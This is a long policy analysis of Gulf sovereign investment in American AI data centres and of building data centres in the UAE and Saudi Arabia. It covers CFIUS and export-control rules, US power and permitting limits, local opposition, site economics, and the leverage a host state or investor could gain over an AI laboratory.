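The Trump administration wants more investment from friendly states and closer scrutiny of China. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a "fast-track" process for investors from "specified allied and partner sources" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2026). HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the policy encourages allied investors who avoid partnerships with America's adversaries.

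The Treasury has since been testing a Known Investor Program, in which investors answer a long questionnaire before they have a deal to file, so that officials already know who owns and runs the fund when a review starts. The programme was still a pilot in September 2026, and the Treasury expected to introduce it in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It would make reviews faster without exempting anyone, since CFIUS says that its jurisdiction and the legal process will not change.

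The Treasury's draft criteria, published in February 2026, do not limit the scheme to named countries (Cleary Trade Watch, *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The scheme would assess each investor separately, whereas the Middle East Institute wants a faster route for the Gulf states as a group. An applicant would need to have filed at least three deals in the previous three years and to expect another within a year, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The big Emirati funds could probably meet those conditions. A Qatari fund would find it harder, because all Qatari investors together made only seven filings of either kind from 2023 to 2025.

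Ties to China could be a bigger obstacle. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* says that candidates would need to have only limited ties to adversary countries through ownership, governance, staff and supply chains. China was the second-largest destination for Gulf funds' money in the first half of 2026, so these funds could find it harder to qualify if officials count a fund's own investments there. Freshfields, a law firm, argues that the scheme needs "a major rethink" because investors could not tell who would qualify or what they would gain.

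In July 2026 BIS made it easier to send chips and other controlled goods to approved bodies in the UAE. Companies on the approved list will also have fewer mandatory CFIUS filings when they invest in American businesses, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. This is because the critical-technology test depends partly on whether the investor could receive the technology under certain exceptions to the export rules.

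The change does much less for Gulf sovereign funds. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) approves Emirati government agencies but not government-owned corporations, which appears to leave out investors such as Mubadala. MGX is not on the approved list either, although BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving it. The state-ownership test still applies, so an Emirati state fund buying 25 per cent of a TID business has to file as before.

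### Whether passive stakes stay passive

A company that needs more money may offer a passive investor a board seat or a veto. A state fund might then use those rights for political purposes, such as favouring its government's allies or learning about technology that its own country wants to develop. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a fund is acting commercially. Vittori and Kumar (2024) warn in *Sovereign Wealth Funds* that funds without adequate transparency requirements are prone to corruption and other failures of governance. Control by a foreign government is one of the factors CFIUS considers when it judges risk.

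Congress gave the committee power in 2018 to review a change in an existing investor's rights, as the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019) explained. The fund in Texas could therefore face a review if it exchanged its passive terms for control, even if it bought no more shares. The committee has no deadline for calling in a deal that the parties never filed, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

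However, officials have to notice the change, and informal influence may leave no new contract for them to find. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible unfiled deals, investigated 90 and asked for filings in nine. They were also monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of the year, but made only 40 site visits. That was little more than half the previous year's number, and the committee disclosed no fines, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes the fall in several such measures partly to the funding gaps, and says fewer agreements with investors also fit the administration's aim of speeding up investment.

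If officials find a serious problem, they can impose temporary restrictions during a review, and the president can order a sale. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, an American business it had already bought. In a national emergency, the president can also freeze a foreign state's assets under separate legislation.

A forced sale of the Texan stake would leave the building, chips and staff in place. But the investor would keep any technical information it had already obtained, so its access has to be restricted from the start.

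## Why would American companies build in the Gulf?

American companies would build in the Gulf mainly because they could build faster there. In the United States, a company with thousands of chips on order may wait years for a grid connection and face opposition from neighbours. A Gulf government can offer land, electricity and permits together, and may help to pay for the site. Money alone doesn't explain the choice, because companies can take Gulf money without building there, as the Stargate partners did in Texas. Supporters of building in the Gulf also argue that if Washington refuses to supply Gulf governments, they will buy from China instead.

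### Is America short of power?

In late 2024, the case for building abroad rested largely on a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Transformer reported that the institute expected AI data centres worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only about 30 gigawatts. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, thought the United States could build only a few five-gigawatt data centres by then, even with government help.

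The forecast compared worldwide demand with American supply, so it did not imply that the United States would be 100 gigawatts short. But it did reflect real delays in adding American power. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that new American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, wait more than two years on average. Imports met 71 per cent of American demand for these transformers in 2023, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could worsen the shortage.

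Companies have since avoided part of the problem by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, also relies on turbines for some of its early capacity, and its first 147 megawatts were running within thirteen months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner. Brookings wrote in August 2026 that the United States had "one of the fastest time-to-power rates in the world", and that its developers were adding on-site generation faster than those in most other major economies.

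Construction figures also suggest that power has held the industry back less than many people expected. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis report (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), counts 33.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due in 2027 in the twenty leading states. Builders have started on about three-quarters of it. That is roughly 25 gigawatts for a single year, close to the entire increase in American generation that the Institute for Progress expected by 2030. The two figures measure different things, because a data centre can also draw on existing power plants, but they make it hard to argue that the United States has run out of room to build data centres.

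Other analysts are less optimistic. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the data-centre projects due worldwide that year could face delays, and that as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction (reported in Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would build only about 25 of the 43 gigawatts he understood SemiAnalysis to forecast for 2027. In reply, SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) listed 40 campuses, totalling more than 24 gigawatts, that were already at an advanced stage of construction. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry, but construction this far along is better evidence than Gerstner's guess.

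On-site gas has limits too. The turbine maker GE Vernova says its turbines are sold out through 2028, and electricity generated on site usually costs more than grid power. On-site gas also suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than those of several gigawatts, so most operators use it only until they get a grid connection. The power shortage is therefore most serious for the largest sites, which frontier laboratories want for training.

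### Will Americans accept more data centres?

Most Americans don't want a data centre nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of respondents to a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026 opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. When the same survey asked a similar question about nuclear power plants, 53 per cent opposed having one in their area. In a follow-up survey in April, half of the opponents of data centres mentioned the resources they use, especially water and energy.

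Opposition to new local data centres has grown since the spring, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July and found that 61 per cent opposed building new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March. Majorities of Democrats (69 per cent), Republicans (54 per cent) and independents (53 per cent) were opposed.

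Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, while almost everyone in the Gallup survey took a side. Gallup's question also mentioned artificial intelligence. The rise between Annenberg's two surveys is therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than a comparison between the two pollsters. Annenberg found no significant change in people's expectations of AI in general over the same months, which suggests they were reacting to the data centres themselves.

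Local governments have responded with moratoriums, which are temporary bans on new projects. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that by early November 2026 a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 moratoriums in force across 45 states. The most common length was one year. Counts of new moratoriums in June 2026 differ. Hunter gives 73, while Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, give 173, up from 8 in June 2025. By Hunter's count, the number fell to 28 in September.

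Two large states have also restricted new data centres. On 14 July New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium on them, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It covers those that need more than 50 megawatts. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and stopped further approvals until it was complete. Developers and other users had asked the Texan grid for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)). That is several times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so many of the requested projects will probably never be built.

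So far the local bans have done little to stop proposed projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis audited about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with moratoriums and found only three, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, that were likely to be late. A ban often doesn't apply to the site, comes after the developer has its permit, or expires before the developer needs one. But the audit left out a pause by the Texan environmental regulator, and it could not count projects that developers never proposed because of the bans.

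In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Such votes were most likely in places where opponents had already organised, so the results may exaggerate hostility in the country as a whole.

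Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. The winning candidates for governor in Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction, and Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. In Georgia, Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies. The effect of data centres on bills had been a contentious issue in the commission's elections a year earlier. But *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cautions that a single issue rarely decides such races, and voters were also worried about the cost of living and corruption.

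Washington has limited power to overrule these decisions. On 3 December President Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, but as Hunter points out, data centres typically don't need a federal permit. At a news conference, Trump also urged communities to "make the deal" with developers and threatened to tax companies that build abroad (Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers*).

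Public opposition is therefore a stronger reason to build abroad in 2028 than in 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders have not yet started on most of it. Barkin and colleagues consider a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to that forecast. A company facing a ban in one county can usually build in another, but it would struggle to replace Texas.

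### What the Gulf offers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare data centres in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or Qatar. They estimated what a 100-megawatt data centre would be worth to its owner over its life, and how much of that value various problems would destroy. For an American site worth about $10 billion, they found:

| Change | Loss of value |
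|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543m |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441m |
| Opening six months late | $353m |
| No state tax breaks | $338m |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60m |

A delay is so costly because the owner loses months of revenue from its chips. If the owner is an AI laboratory, it also falls behind in developing its next model. On these figures, a company should be willing to pay twice the American price for electricity to open a year earlier.

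The study finds that building in the Gulf is only two months faster, which is too little to make this a powerful argument for going there. A typical project takes about 22 months in the UAE, from final approval to the first running chips, and 24 in the United States. Together with other cost differences, that makes an Emirati site worth about 3.5 per cent more than an American one, or roughly $350 million. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would be worth more than twice as much. The estimate leaves out the war with Iran. When the study added a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and insurance against attack, the Emirati site became worth slightly less than the American one.

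The UAE's speed advantage may be greater than two months. The study's estimates begin only after a developer has its main permits and a source of power, and a government that wants the project can shorten that earlier stage too. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise an AI campus, while an American developer may have to negotiate with several utilities, a regional grid operator, landowners and local councils. The American estimate also assumes a favourable state such as Texas, and the study came out in June 2026, before Abbott's pause. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training, and the UAE's advantage may be larger for a campus of several gigawatts, where on-site gas is less practical.

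If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth in the study's ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. American delays are therefore a reason to build abroad, but only partly a reason to choose the Gulf.

Cheap electricity matters less than Gulf officials suggest. Commercial power in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50 per cent less than the world average, according to a report by the consultancy Roland Berger cited by Middle East Eye. Amin Nasser, head of the state oil company Aramco, has promoted the kingdom to AI companies by pointing to its low energy costs. But under the Carnegie study's main assumptions, an American AI data centre spends less than 5 per cent of its revenue on electricity. Halving the American electricity price would add about $220 million, or around 2 per cent, to the site's value, assuming a price cut helps as much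 as an equal price rise hurts.

The low Saudi electricity price may not last, either. The government charges less than the electricity costs to generate, which it can afford while data centres use about 1 per cent of the national supply. KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, projects that AI data centres could use as much as 11.6 per cent by 2030 if they grow quickly. AGSI argues that the subsidy could then strain the budget and the state might pass some of the cost on to the data centres.

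Cheap land and labour make even less difference. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and they cost much the same everywhere.

Companies that need Gulf capital can also spend it in America, unless the investor insists on a site in the Gulf. But a Gulf partner that provides the money, land and power connection together saves a developer from arranging each separately, which helps when speed matters so much.

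The Gulf could give a particular American laboratory a large site sooner than it could get one at home, but it could not replace a stalled American build-out. When the UAE and Saudi deals were announced in 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that the Middle East would have more than six gigawatts of data centres running by 2030, and thought the total could well be higher. Even 12 gigawatts would be less than a fifth of what the firm expects the United States to add in 2028 alone. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI, but these amounts don't support that yet.

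### Would the Gulf turn to China?

The strategic argument for building in the Gulf applies even without an American shortage. Its supporters expect that if Washington withholds chips, Gulf governments will buy Chinese AI equipment instead. American companies would lose the sales, and the United States would lose influence over how those countries use AI. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that supplying partners can "crowd out China's expanding sphere of technology influence". Once a country's engineers and companies have built their systems around one supplier's chips and software, switching is expensive, so early sales can affect which supplier they buy from later.

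But China has few advanced chips to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its production of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025, and expect only 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. They judge that China has enough land and electricity to run every chip it can plausibly make, so each chip it exported would leave one fewer for its own laboratories. Beijing might accept that loss to win an important customer and equip a modest data centre in the Gulf, but it could hardly supply enough chips for a five-gigawatt campus.

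The behaviour of Gulf companies also counts against the argument, at least in the short term. G42 had Chinese suppliers, so the possibility was real. But in 2024, while Microsoft was still waiting for some of the American licences it needed for its work with G42, G42 said it was cutting those ties and promised not to deal with any company on the American export-control list. Saudi Arabia was reportedly reducing its involvement with Chinese firms as well. Both were under American pressure, and they wanted American chips more than they wanted to keep their Chinese ties.

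However, they did so hoping to get those chips. A permanent refusal would have removed their reason to cut ties with China, so the events of 2024 are better evidence for supplying chips on conditions than for supplying none. China's weakness may also be temporary. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and CNAS warns that China could eventually offer other countries a complete alternative to American suppliers. A Gulf government that had spent years under an American ban would then be an obvious customer.

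How much American chipmakers would lose if Washington blocked sales to the Gulf depends on whether they have chips to spare. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips could replace power as the industry's main shortage. Nvidia would then lose little if Washington blocked a sale to Abu Dhabi, because it could sell the chips to someone else. Cloud companies have more to lose, because they can't serve every Gulf customer from data centres in Virginia.

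Even if the argument is right, it doesn't require building the largest clusters in the Gulf. CNAS supports data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards, but wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to supply other partners with "subfrontier levels of compute". A Gulf ministry that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office needs enough chips to run good models, and American companies can supply those chips without training their next model in the Gulf.

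### Which work the case covers

The case is strongest for inference that serves people in and around the Gulf. Nearby data centres can reply to them faster, and some governments require companies to keep certain data inside the country. An American cloud company that wants those customers would need a regional data centre even if power and local approval were easy to get in the United States.

The case for building in the Gulf is weaker for inference that serves people elsewhere. A chatbot's users may notice a slow reply, but someone who gives an AI agent an hour's work will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second. A company could therefore run such jobs in the Gulf for customers in Europe or America, but it could also run them in Canada or Finland. A Gulf site would have to win that business on price and how soon it could open. AGSI questions whether Saudi data centres can sell as much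 computing power as their plans require.

A laboratory would train a model in the Gulf only to get a very large amount of power in one place sooner than it could at home. In December 2026 that advantage looks modest, because American companies are still building quickly. The advantage would grow if Texas stopped issuing permits for a long time or if turbine makers could not keep up with demand. A laboratory could then have to choose between training its next model in Abu Dhabi and training it a year later in America.

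## Who gains leverage from the money, and who from the site?

A Gulf state has more leverage over an American laboratory that depends on a data centre in the Gulf than over one that took Gulf money for a data centre in Texas. As the host, the state can shut down the machines within hours, and the laboratory may need two years to replace them. As an investor, it can refuse to pay for the next building, which hurts only if the laboratory can't find the money elsewhere. The United States has leverage over Gulf sites too, because they need American chips, but cutting off the supply takes months or years to have much effect.

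### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a smelter beside a mine because the mine's owner has promised it cheap ore. At the promised price, the smelter is worth what it cost. No other mine is close enough to supply it, and its land and scrap would sell for only $30 million. Once the smelter is built, the mine's owner can raise the price of ore until the smelter has lost almost $70 million of its value, and the company will still lose less by paying than by closing. If the owner had asked for that price before construction, the company would have built somewhere else.

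Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise when one party must spend money on something that would be worth much less outside the deal, and no contract can cover everything that might happen afterwards. Going to court may help against a private company, but it helps less against a government that can change the law.

A company will concede no more than it would lose by refusing, after making the best alternative arrangements it can. Whether it believes a threat depends on how much the other side would lose by carrying it out. A state's leverage over a data centre's users therefore depends less on the price of the building than on how quickly they could replace it.

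American companies have lost this kind of bargain in the Gulf before. Four owned Aramco and had developed Saudi Arabia's oilfields, which they could not take elsewhere. The Saudi government acquired a quarter of Aramco in 1973 and all of it by 1980, and compensated the companies. Specialists in foreign investment call this the "obsolescing bargain", because a company's terms tend to get worse once it has spent its money and can no longer threaten to stay away.

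Chips and other computing equipment make up most of a data centre's cost, and unlike an oilfield, they could be flown to another country. But they would need a new building with enough power, and the host country's customs officers would have to let them leave.

### A quarrel over a campus in Texas

In a hypothetical example, a Gulf fund owns 20 per cent of a $50 billion campus in Texas, which would have about one gigawatt of capacity at Stargate's planned cost per gigawatt. The owners have borrowed nothing, so the fund's share cost $10 billion. The fund's government then falls out with Washington over an arms sale and tells the fund to put pressure on the Americans.

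If the campus is finished, the fund has little leverage. It has spent its $10 billion on buildings and chips and can't ask for the money back. It can sell its shares, but if it has to sell quickly at 20 per cent below their value, it will lose $2 billion. The campus would then have a new part-owner, but the laboratory that uses it would lose no computing power. Washington, however, can threaten the fund, because the president can freeze a foreign state's assets in the United States in a national emergency.

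The fund has more bargaining power while the campus is half built. Suppose it has paid $5 billion and refuses to pay the other $5 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre $178 million. If the loss is proportional to size, a three-month search for a new investor would cost the owners of a one-gigawatt campus about $1.8 billion.

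They could avoid the delay by borrowing the missing money. At 10 per cent interest, a three-month loan of $5 billion would cost $125 million, so they would have no reason to offer the fund a concession worth more than that. The fund's threat would be much stronger in a credit crisis, when nobody would lend.

Texas has the host's power over this campus. Governor Abbott's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 shows that American states can also change the terms after a company has committed. But the company can sue in an independent court or lobby the legislature, and neither the governor nor the legislature is likely to want to obtain an American laboratory's models for a foreign government.

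### The same quarrel over a campus in Abu Dhabi

Now suppose an American laboratory has five gigawatts of computing capacity, one of them at a campus in Abu Dhabi for which it has paid $50 billion. The Emirati government wants the same arms sale and tells the state electricity company to disconnect the campus until Washington agrees.

| Time since the cut | What happens | Illustrative loss |
|---|---|---|
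| First hours | Backup generators run until their fuel is gone. Police at the gate turn away fuel lorries and engineers. | A fifth of the laboratory's computing power |
| First week | The laboratory moves customers' requests to its other sites and stops some research to make room. Any training run in Abu Dhabi halts. | Slower service and a delayed model |
| Three months | It has found half a gigawatt to rent from cloud companies. | $6bn of computing so far |
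| Two years | It opens a replacement campus in the United States. | A further $21bn of computing, plus $50bn to build the campus |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a gigawatt would earn nearly $2 billion. The laboratory goes without all of that computing for three months and half of it for another 21, a loss of about $27 billion. The true figure could be lower, because computing on older chips gets cheaper, or much higher if the delay let a competitor release a better model first.

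Under these assumptions, losing the site would cost the laboratory about $77 billion: $27 billion of computing and $50 billion for the replacement campus. To avoid that loss, it would make any concession worth less than $77 billion. The corresponding figures in Texas were $125 million with a loan and $1.8 billion without one. A laboratory can't approve an arms sale, but it can lobby the people who do, and so can its investors and largest customers, so a threat to one company can become pressure on the American government.

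If the laboratory rented the campus from an Emirati company and lost access to it, the laboratory would not lose $50 billion of its own, and the Emirati company would lose the rent. But the laboratory would still lose a fifth of its computing power, and it could not quickly rent that much elsewhere when chips are scarce.

The loss can also be more serious than the 20 per cent figure suggests. If the laboratory's other four gigawatts are split among eight sites of half a gigawatt each, its largest single cluster is in Abu Dhabi, and the laboratory may have nowhere else to finish a very large training run. To resume the run elsewhere, it also needs a recent saved copy of the model outside the country. If the campus is used only to answer questions from users in the region, the damage is smaller, because the other sites can take over much of the work with slightly slower replies.

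Abu Dhabi would also stand to lose, because Washington could freeze its American investments, including stakes like the one in Texas. Gulf money in America therefore acts partly as security for American machines in the Gulf. But freezing a stake would not restore the power supply, and Abu Dhabi is rich enough to wait. CNAS cites reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls $1.5 trillion of sovereign wealth. A $10 billion stake is less than one per cent of that. He also chairs G42, so he has a large say over both the money and the site.

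### Demands short of a shutdown

A host state can get a lot from a data centre operator without interfering with its power supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can tax the operator, make cloud companies work with local partners, require them to keep certain data in the country and encourage them to share knowledge. They argue that a government finds it easier to regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory than with one serving it from another continent. The government might also delay visas for engineers, or ask for cheap computing time for its ministries. The company would probably accept each of these measures, because leaving would cost more.

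Allied governments have many of the same powers. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own rules on intelligence and data, which don't always suit American interests. The Gulf differs mainly in how few people can stop a ruler from changing the rules. According to CNAS, all executive, legislative and judicial authority in the UAE ultimately rests with the rulers of the seven emirates, and the Saudi ruler can change laws within weeks if they get in the way of his plans. This helps a developer who wants permission quickly, but the ruler could withdraw it just as fast.

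The Emirati and Saudi governments have proposed a partial remedy called "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government keep its data in a Gulf data centre under its own law. CSIS counts the proposal among the region's attractions. It might protect a customer from a local court order if the host kept its promise, but it would not protect against a power cut.

If an American company operates the data centre, the host state has fewer ways to interfere unnoticed. It can shut the site or pass a law, but it can't log in to the machines and choose whose work runs on them. An operator close to the state could slow down one customer's jobs or put another's first, and the customer who lost out might take months to prove it. Brookings therefore expects the risks to depend on whether an American hyperscaler or a foreign company operates the site, what work the site does, and the host's relations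 with Washington.

### Money and the next funding round

An investor has the most bargaining power before it pays. Interconnected's *The Middle East Swings to American AI* describes cheap capital and energy as two of the region's strongest advantages, and says Gulf rulers used them to bargain with both the United States and China. They chose the American side in May 2025, which the article describes as predictable because American companies had better products. The Gulf could use its money to win attention and better terms, but Chinese chips would still not have been a good substitute for American ones.

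This kind of leverage lasts if a company has to keep raising money. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei accepted that the plan would "enrich dictators". But he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

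The decision was a change of course. Amodei had previously argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money, according to an earlier CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Amodei wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an "ethical reversal".

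The message is good evidence that the head of a leading laboratory thought Gulf money would be hard to replace. But he was defending an unpopular decision to his staff, which gave him a reason to stress how badly the company needed the money. The message also doesn't show a Gulf government making demands. The amount of money available was enough to change the company's policy before any investor had a stake it could use to threaten the company.

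Amodei wanted a narrowly limited, purely financial investment. Such terms can keep an investor away from the technology and the board, but they can't oblige it to invest again. MGX later joined two of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026. A company that raises money every few months has an incentive not to offend a large backer. It might, for example, say less about how that backer's government uses AI, even if nobody asked it to.

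How much Anthropic would lose by offending MGX depends on who else would invest. If MGX supplied $5 billion of the $65 billion round in May, which is only a guess, then without MGX Anthropic would have had to find about 8 per cent of the money elsewhere or raise less. There are large funds outside the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. But the Norwegian fund mostly buys listed shares and bonds, so it is a poor substitute for MGX while Anthropic's shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

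A refusal to invest also gives the laboratory more warning than a power cut does. Its existing machines keep running while it looks for another backer, borrows or postpones a project. The threat becomes serious when the laboratory has already ordered chips and signed leases that it can't afford without the next funding round.

### America's hold over a Gulf site

A data centre in the Gulf depends on American companies for regular spare parts and software updates, and usually for AI models. It also needs new export licences to expand or to replace old chips with better ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to remain competitive, so a version running in a local data centre soon falls behind if its provider stops supporting it.

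A cluster of chips goes out of date within a few years, so the host's bargaining power is strongest just after a large delivery and weakens as the chips age and it needs the next one. Washington keeps more leverage if it approves chips in yearly batches than if it lets a host stock up in advance. Oil companies in Saudi Arabia had no such advantage, because a well can produce for decades after its foreign owner has gone.

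But this leverage works slowly. If 5 per cent of a site's chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, about 90 per cent would still work after two years. In a month-long dispute, the host can do far more damage by cutting the power than Washington can by banning exports.

The working chips might even become more useful for some purposes. CNAS reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. After two years, the same cluster could train a model that would originally have needed a cluster eight times as powerful. Laboratories elsewhere would have the same efficiency gains and newer chips, so the host would fall behind the frontier, but it would still have a capable system for its own needs.

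American companies can act faster through software. An operator could cancel local logins, delete model weights remotely and stop sending updates, which would make it harder for a host to use a cluster it had seized. But a host that only wanted to deprive the laboratory of the machines could leave them switched off.

Supplier leverage has already changed Gulf companies' behaviour, though perhaps less than Washington hoped. G42 gave up its Chinese investments under American pressure, but according to CNAS they reportedly went to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

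CNAS expects the UAE to keep accepting American conditions while it has no other source of advanced chips, and advises Washington to keep checking whether that is still true. It also asks what would happen if the UAE built enough computing capacity to overtake the United States and no longer needed American partners. On present plans that is a distant possibility. But Washington loses some leverage with each chip that reaches Abu Dhabi, because it can no longer threaten to withhold it.

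In *From Crude to Compute*, a study for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2025) is more confident about mutual dependence. Because each side has what the other lacks, he sees a chance to tie the region to American technology before China can supply chips for gigawatt-sized sites abroad. The General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture-capital firm, supported the study.

Soliman wants a formal agreement that would guarantee Gulf states access to American chips. This would make it safer for them to invest in data centres, because Washington could also use its leverage against them once they had built. A state that spent $50 billion on a campus and then lost its chip licences would be left with ageing machines. But a guarantee would also weaken Washington's best response if a host misused its power, which is to withhold chips. The agreement would need to specify when the guarantee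 lapses and who decides.

### Would a host state use its power?

Gulf governments are building data centres partly to gain influence. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* says they understand that a major role in both energy and computing could give them "new geo-economic leverage" in the coming decades. But they can gain influence by being useful to many customers, without ever threatening any of them.

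The UAE's plans depend on customers believing that their work is safe there. A host country that cut off an American laboratory would frighten other companies, which could stop signing new contracts. Those with machines in the country would look for ways to move their work. Soliman warns that Gulf states could end up with "stranded assets", data centres without the customers or skilled staff to make them productive, and compares them to China's empty new cities.

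The customers also have other options for now. According to AGSI, American frontier laboratories have secured most of their training capacity through 2027 in long-term deals with large American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A Gulf host that wants their business from 2028 has to win their trust before then.

Competition within the region also limits the Gulf states' leverage. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building rival data centres instead of pooling their computing capacity or buying chips together, which weakens their bargaining position with American suppliers. A laboratory that had a dispute with one of them could also turn to the other. Soliman recommends that the six Gulf monarchies eventually join their national systems into one network to avoid waste, but this could also make it easier for them to act together against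 a customer.

These restraints are strongest when a host expects many years of profitable business. They would matter less in a war, or if a ruler thought a single concession was worth more than his country's reputation. They also do little to prevent private pressure, because a minister can remind a company how much it has invested without other customers hearing about it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the restraints would fail when they mattered most. In his 2024 essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the clusters companies were then planning might train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the race to build AGI became intense, a Gulf dictatorship might seize the data centres and use them to build its own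 AGI. Even an implicit threat to do this, he wrote, would leave AGI at a dictator's mercy. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a good reputation might not be enough, because a ruler might care little about future rental income if the winner of such a race gained a lasting advantage over every other country. But his scenario requires more than a power cut. The host would have to keep the machines running without their American operator, find people who could use them and obtain a model worth running. It might steal the laboratory's model or use one whose developer publishes the weights. Training its own would take time, during which the United States could respond.

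He also thought the United States didn't need to take the risk, because it had enough natural gas to power even the largest clusters. He blamed climate commitments and slow permits for pushing companies towards the Gulf. American developers have since relied heavily on gas, which supports his view that they could build much more at home, but powering the single 100-gigawatt cluster he forecast for about 2030 would be much harder.

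The Gulf states also depend on the United States. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that they have staked their fortunes on American technology, and that it is unclear whether the alliance will bring them growth or make them more vulnerable. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 gave them a reason to worry about becoming more vulnerable. A host that needs American help to defend itself is less likely to cut off an American laboratory.

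### How far the comparison with Taiwan goes

Brookings compares the possible dependence on foreign data centres to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. Companies concentrated chipmaking there because it was efficient, and governments later found that they could not easily replace it. Brookings argues that if training clusters that are slow and costly to rebuild became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new security commitments to defend them.

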